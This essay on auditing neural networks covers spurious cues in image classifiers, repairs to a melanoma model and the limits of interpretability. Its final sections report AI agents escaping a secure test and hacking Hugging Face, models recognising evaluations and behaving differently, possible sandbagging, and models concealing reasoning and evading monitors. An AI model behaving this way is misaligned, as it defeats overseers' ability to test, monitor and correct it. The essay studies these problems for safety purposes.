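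The researchers audited a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To recognise oxen, it used neurons for carts, palm trees and Indian people, which often appear with oxen in the training pictures. The researchers first found the neurons for palm trees and Indian people, along with a watermark neuron, by manually inspecting neurons that matched none of their descriptions. The neuron for Indian people also contributed to the labels "butcher shop", "scale" and "rickshaw".

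Dreyer and colleagues then used an image generator to make pictures that contained these cues but no ox. They measured the probability that the network gives a random real ox picture a higher "ox" score than a random generated one. With a single cue, such as palm trees, that probability was above 98%. With a cart, palm trees and an Indian person together, it fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five guesses for more than half of these pictures. Someone who tested each cue separately would have concluded that the cues barely affected the network.

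The audit covered 26 more categories, and in every one the network used something that was not on the list of valid concepts. It used snow to recognise shovels and children to recognise screwdrivers. Relying on snow does little harm in a program that sorts holiday pictures, because snow really is evidence of a shovel in most photo collections, but it would matter much more in a robot that has to find a shovel in a garage. The researchers were more worried about a neuron for dark-skinned people that contributed to the label "steel drum", because it might lead to unfair treatment.

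### Finding a fault and removing it

In the same paper, Dreyer and colleagues found and repaired a fault in a network that had learned to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. Some of its neurons responded to signs that dermatologists use, such as a blue-white veil over the mole. Others responded to reddish skin, blue plasters and rulers. The network treated reddish skin and plasters as strong evidence against melanoma, and rulers as slight evidence for it.

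The researchers tried two repairs. In the first, they switched off the 40 neurons they had labelled as spurious, out of 512 in the last layer before the output. In the second, they removed training pictures that contained these artefacts, pasted artificial artefacts onto other pictures at random so that rulers and plasters no longer correlated with the diagnosis, and retrained the network. Both repairs improved accuracy on pictures without artefacts. For melanomas in those pictures, it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

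But switching off the neurons hardly fixed the fault. When the researchers added a red tint to pictures of harmless skin conditions, the network's accuracy still fell by more than 20 percentage points without those neurons. Only retraining made it much less sensitive to the artefacts. The remaining 472 neurons presumably carried enough information about redness to replace those switched off, as the second stripe detector did in the zebra example.

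An auditor who trusted the labels would have switched off the 40 neurons and wrongly declared the network repaired. Only a behavioural test revealed that the fault remained. The researchers had used the audit to choose which artefacts to test and which to paste into the training pictures, so inspecting the network and testing it helped with different steps. The case also partly supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim, in their AI Frontiers essay, that safety can improve without a mechanistic understanding of the network, since retraining it did not require tracing a circuit.

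Switching off parts of a network sometimes works well. For example, weakening a few connections made CLIP much less sensitive to misleading written labels. Success seems to depend on how many other routes carry the same information, and auditors usually have to try it to find out.

SemanticLens can also miss faults. It describes a neuron by the pictures that activate it most, so it can miss a second role the neuron plays at weaker activations. It relies on CLIP to identify what those pictures have in common, so auditors are using one poorly understood network to describe another. If CLIP doesn't distinguish two kinds of rash, the audit won't either. Dreyer and colleagues also found that neurons in vision transformers were less clear than those in convolutional networks. This is a problem because most large image networks are now transformers.

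A list of the faults an audit found doesn't show how many it missed. One way to estimate that number is to plant faults and see whether auditors find them. Amodei describes such an exercise with a language model at Anthropic. One team gave the model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

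The statistical limits of clean tests also apply to these exercises. Auditors who find all five of five planted faults could still miss up to 45% of faults of that kind, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that they miss fewer than 5%, they would have to find 59 in a row. Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than faults that develop on their own, so even finding every planted fault would be limited evidence of how well auditors find faults in an ordinary network.

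### Fifty million pairs

To claim that a network has no dangerous behaviour, auditors would need to know that they had left nothing out, and Neel Nanda doubts that anyone can guarantee this. In his example from Hindustan Times, someone could correctly describe the neurons for pointed objects and for socks without ever suspecting that the two are dangerous together.

Even an accurate description of every neuron in a network would not describe what every group of neurons does. A network with 10,000 neurons, about as many as InceptionV1 has, contains 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 ≈ 50 million pairs. Checking one pair per second would take about 19 months, which is feasible for a computer. Checking the 167 billion groups of three at the same speed would take about 5,300 years, and there are many more groups of four.

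Cammarata replies with his crossword argument, that explanations constrain one another. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, he counts the size of modern networks as an advantage, because larger networks have narrower neurons. Whether these constraints help with combinations depends on how the network uses those combinations.

The simplest combination passes through a later neuron. Suppose a is 1 when a picture contains a pointed object, b is 1 when it contains socks, and both are otherwise 0. A later neuron computes

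y = ReLU(a + b − 1)

This is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Someone who has described only a and b will miss the combination until they also describe y and find a neuron for pointed objects with socks. An auditor who works through the whole network this way has to check 10,000 neurons instead of 50 million pairs. This is the strongest case for Cammarata's reply, and it supports his advice to study the whole network, not only the parts that look relevant.

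In other combinations, the cues' contributions simply add up. Suppose "ox" enters the five best guesses when its score exceeds 10, and a cart, a palm tree and an Indian person each contribute 4 points. Any two cues give only 8 points, but all three give 12. No neuron stands for the combination, but anyone with the list of contributions can predict the result by addition. ResNet-50 may not add its cues this neatly, but its mistake with oxen could have had this kind of cause.

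Counting pairs therefore overstates the difficulty wherever combinations pass through readable neurons or add up in a simple way, and understates it when hundreds of neurons act together over many layers, each contributing only a little. Nobody knows how much of the behaviour of a network like DINOv3 comes from the easier combinations.

Unexplained neurons are a further problem. If 2% of 10,000 neurons remain unexplained, about 4% of the pairs, or two million, and about 6% of the groups of three include at least one of them. Auditors cannot assume that unreadable neurons are unimportant. According to The Register's *DeepMind boffins brain-damage AI to find out what makes it tick* (2018), DeepMind researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers and found that removing readable ones, such as cat neurons, did little damage to performance. Backup neurons may explain part of this result. Still,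 the researchers concluded that they would have to explain all the neurons, not just the easy ones.

An explanation can also be complete for one set of data and wrong for another. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a study of the language model BERT that found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron. When the researchers switched to a different collection of text, the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentence. Cross-checking against neighbouring neurons might not reveal such a mistake if their descriptions came from the same data.

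Engineers can limit the harm an image classifier does without understanding the network, as long as they control what happens with its output. The output is always one of a fixed list of labels, so the worst the classifier can do is give the wrong one. Engineers can go through the list and ask what would happen after each mistake. If the network only sorts holiday photographs, no mistake can do much harm. If it decides when a car should brake, they can add a second sensor that doesn't depend on it.

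### Agents that recognise a test

That protection is much weaker for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little human involvement, because their possible actions can't all be listed. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An image classifier could not have done this, whatever its neurons represented, because it can only return a label.

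Some lessons from image networks also apply to agents. Agents are trained by gradient descent too, so researchers face the same problems with backup parts, unexplained neurons and rare inputs. The same statistical limits apply, but small failure rates are more serious because agents act in long sequences. If each step has a 0.03% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, a task with 1,000 steps has a 26% chance of at least one failure. Many agents also use image encoders to read screenshots and photographs, so an agent can take the wrong action because its encoder misread an image.

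Behavioural evidence is different, however, because a language model can work out that it is being tested and change its answers for that reason. An ordinary image classifier's test results can be unrepresentative, but it doesn't recognise tests, and it gives the same label to the same picture in a laboratory and in a hospital. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a November 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, lists more signs of evaluation awareness than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such signs in 41.1% of its samples when GPT-6 Astra reasoned at length, according to Forkast. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-6 Astra's system card that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

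A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, but if it behaves better, the usual calculation of its failure rate can be far too low. Digital Today reports that an older model, GPT-5.2, recognised OpenAI's ordinary tests 99.72% of the time. A model with the same recognition rate might never misbehave when it recognises a test, but misbehave in 1% of all other cases. It would fail to recognise only 28 out of 10,000 tests, so there is a 75% chance that the testers would see no misbehaviour. They would conclude that the failure rate was below 0.03%, when it could be more than 30 times as high in real use.

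OpenAI's Deployment Simulation is a partial remedy that makes tests more like real use. GPT-5.2 identified 5.12% of these simulations as tests, close to the 5.38% of real requests that it mistook for tests. At that rate, the testers in the example would see about 95 cases of misbehaviour instead of probably none. But a faithful imitation of ordinary use contains few rare situations, so it has the same weakness as a random sample of pictures. Testers who add rare and dangerous situations risk making the test recognisable again.

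Evaluation awareness can also distort measurements of what a model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's tests of biological knowledge, while one outside evaluator found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model noticed the tests and held back, but differences between the tests could also explain the results, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right. Bensinger reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder".

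If a model's behaviour is less trustworthy, evidence from inside it is more valuable. Amodei argues that behaviour is especially unreliable evidence about deceit, because a deceptive model would also try to look honest. Researchers have already found some evidence inside models. When they suppressed a signal related to being tested in Claude Sonnet 4.5, it misbehaved more. But interpretability tools are no more complete for agents than for image networks. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams produced different maps of the features in the same language model.

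Developers also read a model's written reasoning, but this evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than earlier models to conceal or disguise its reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitors in some tests. But Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra was easier to monitor by its actions alone than the model before it. Monitoring actions doesn't require understanding the network, and it works in real use as well as in tests. Such a monitor can only catch what an agent has already begun to do, so it is most useful where someone can still stop or reverse the action.
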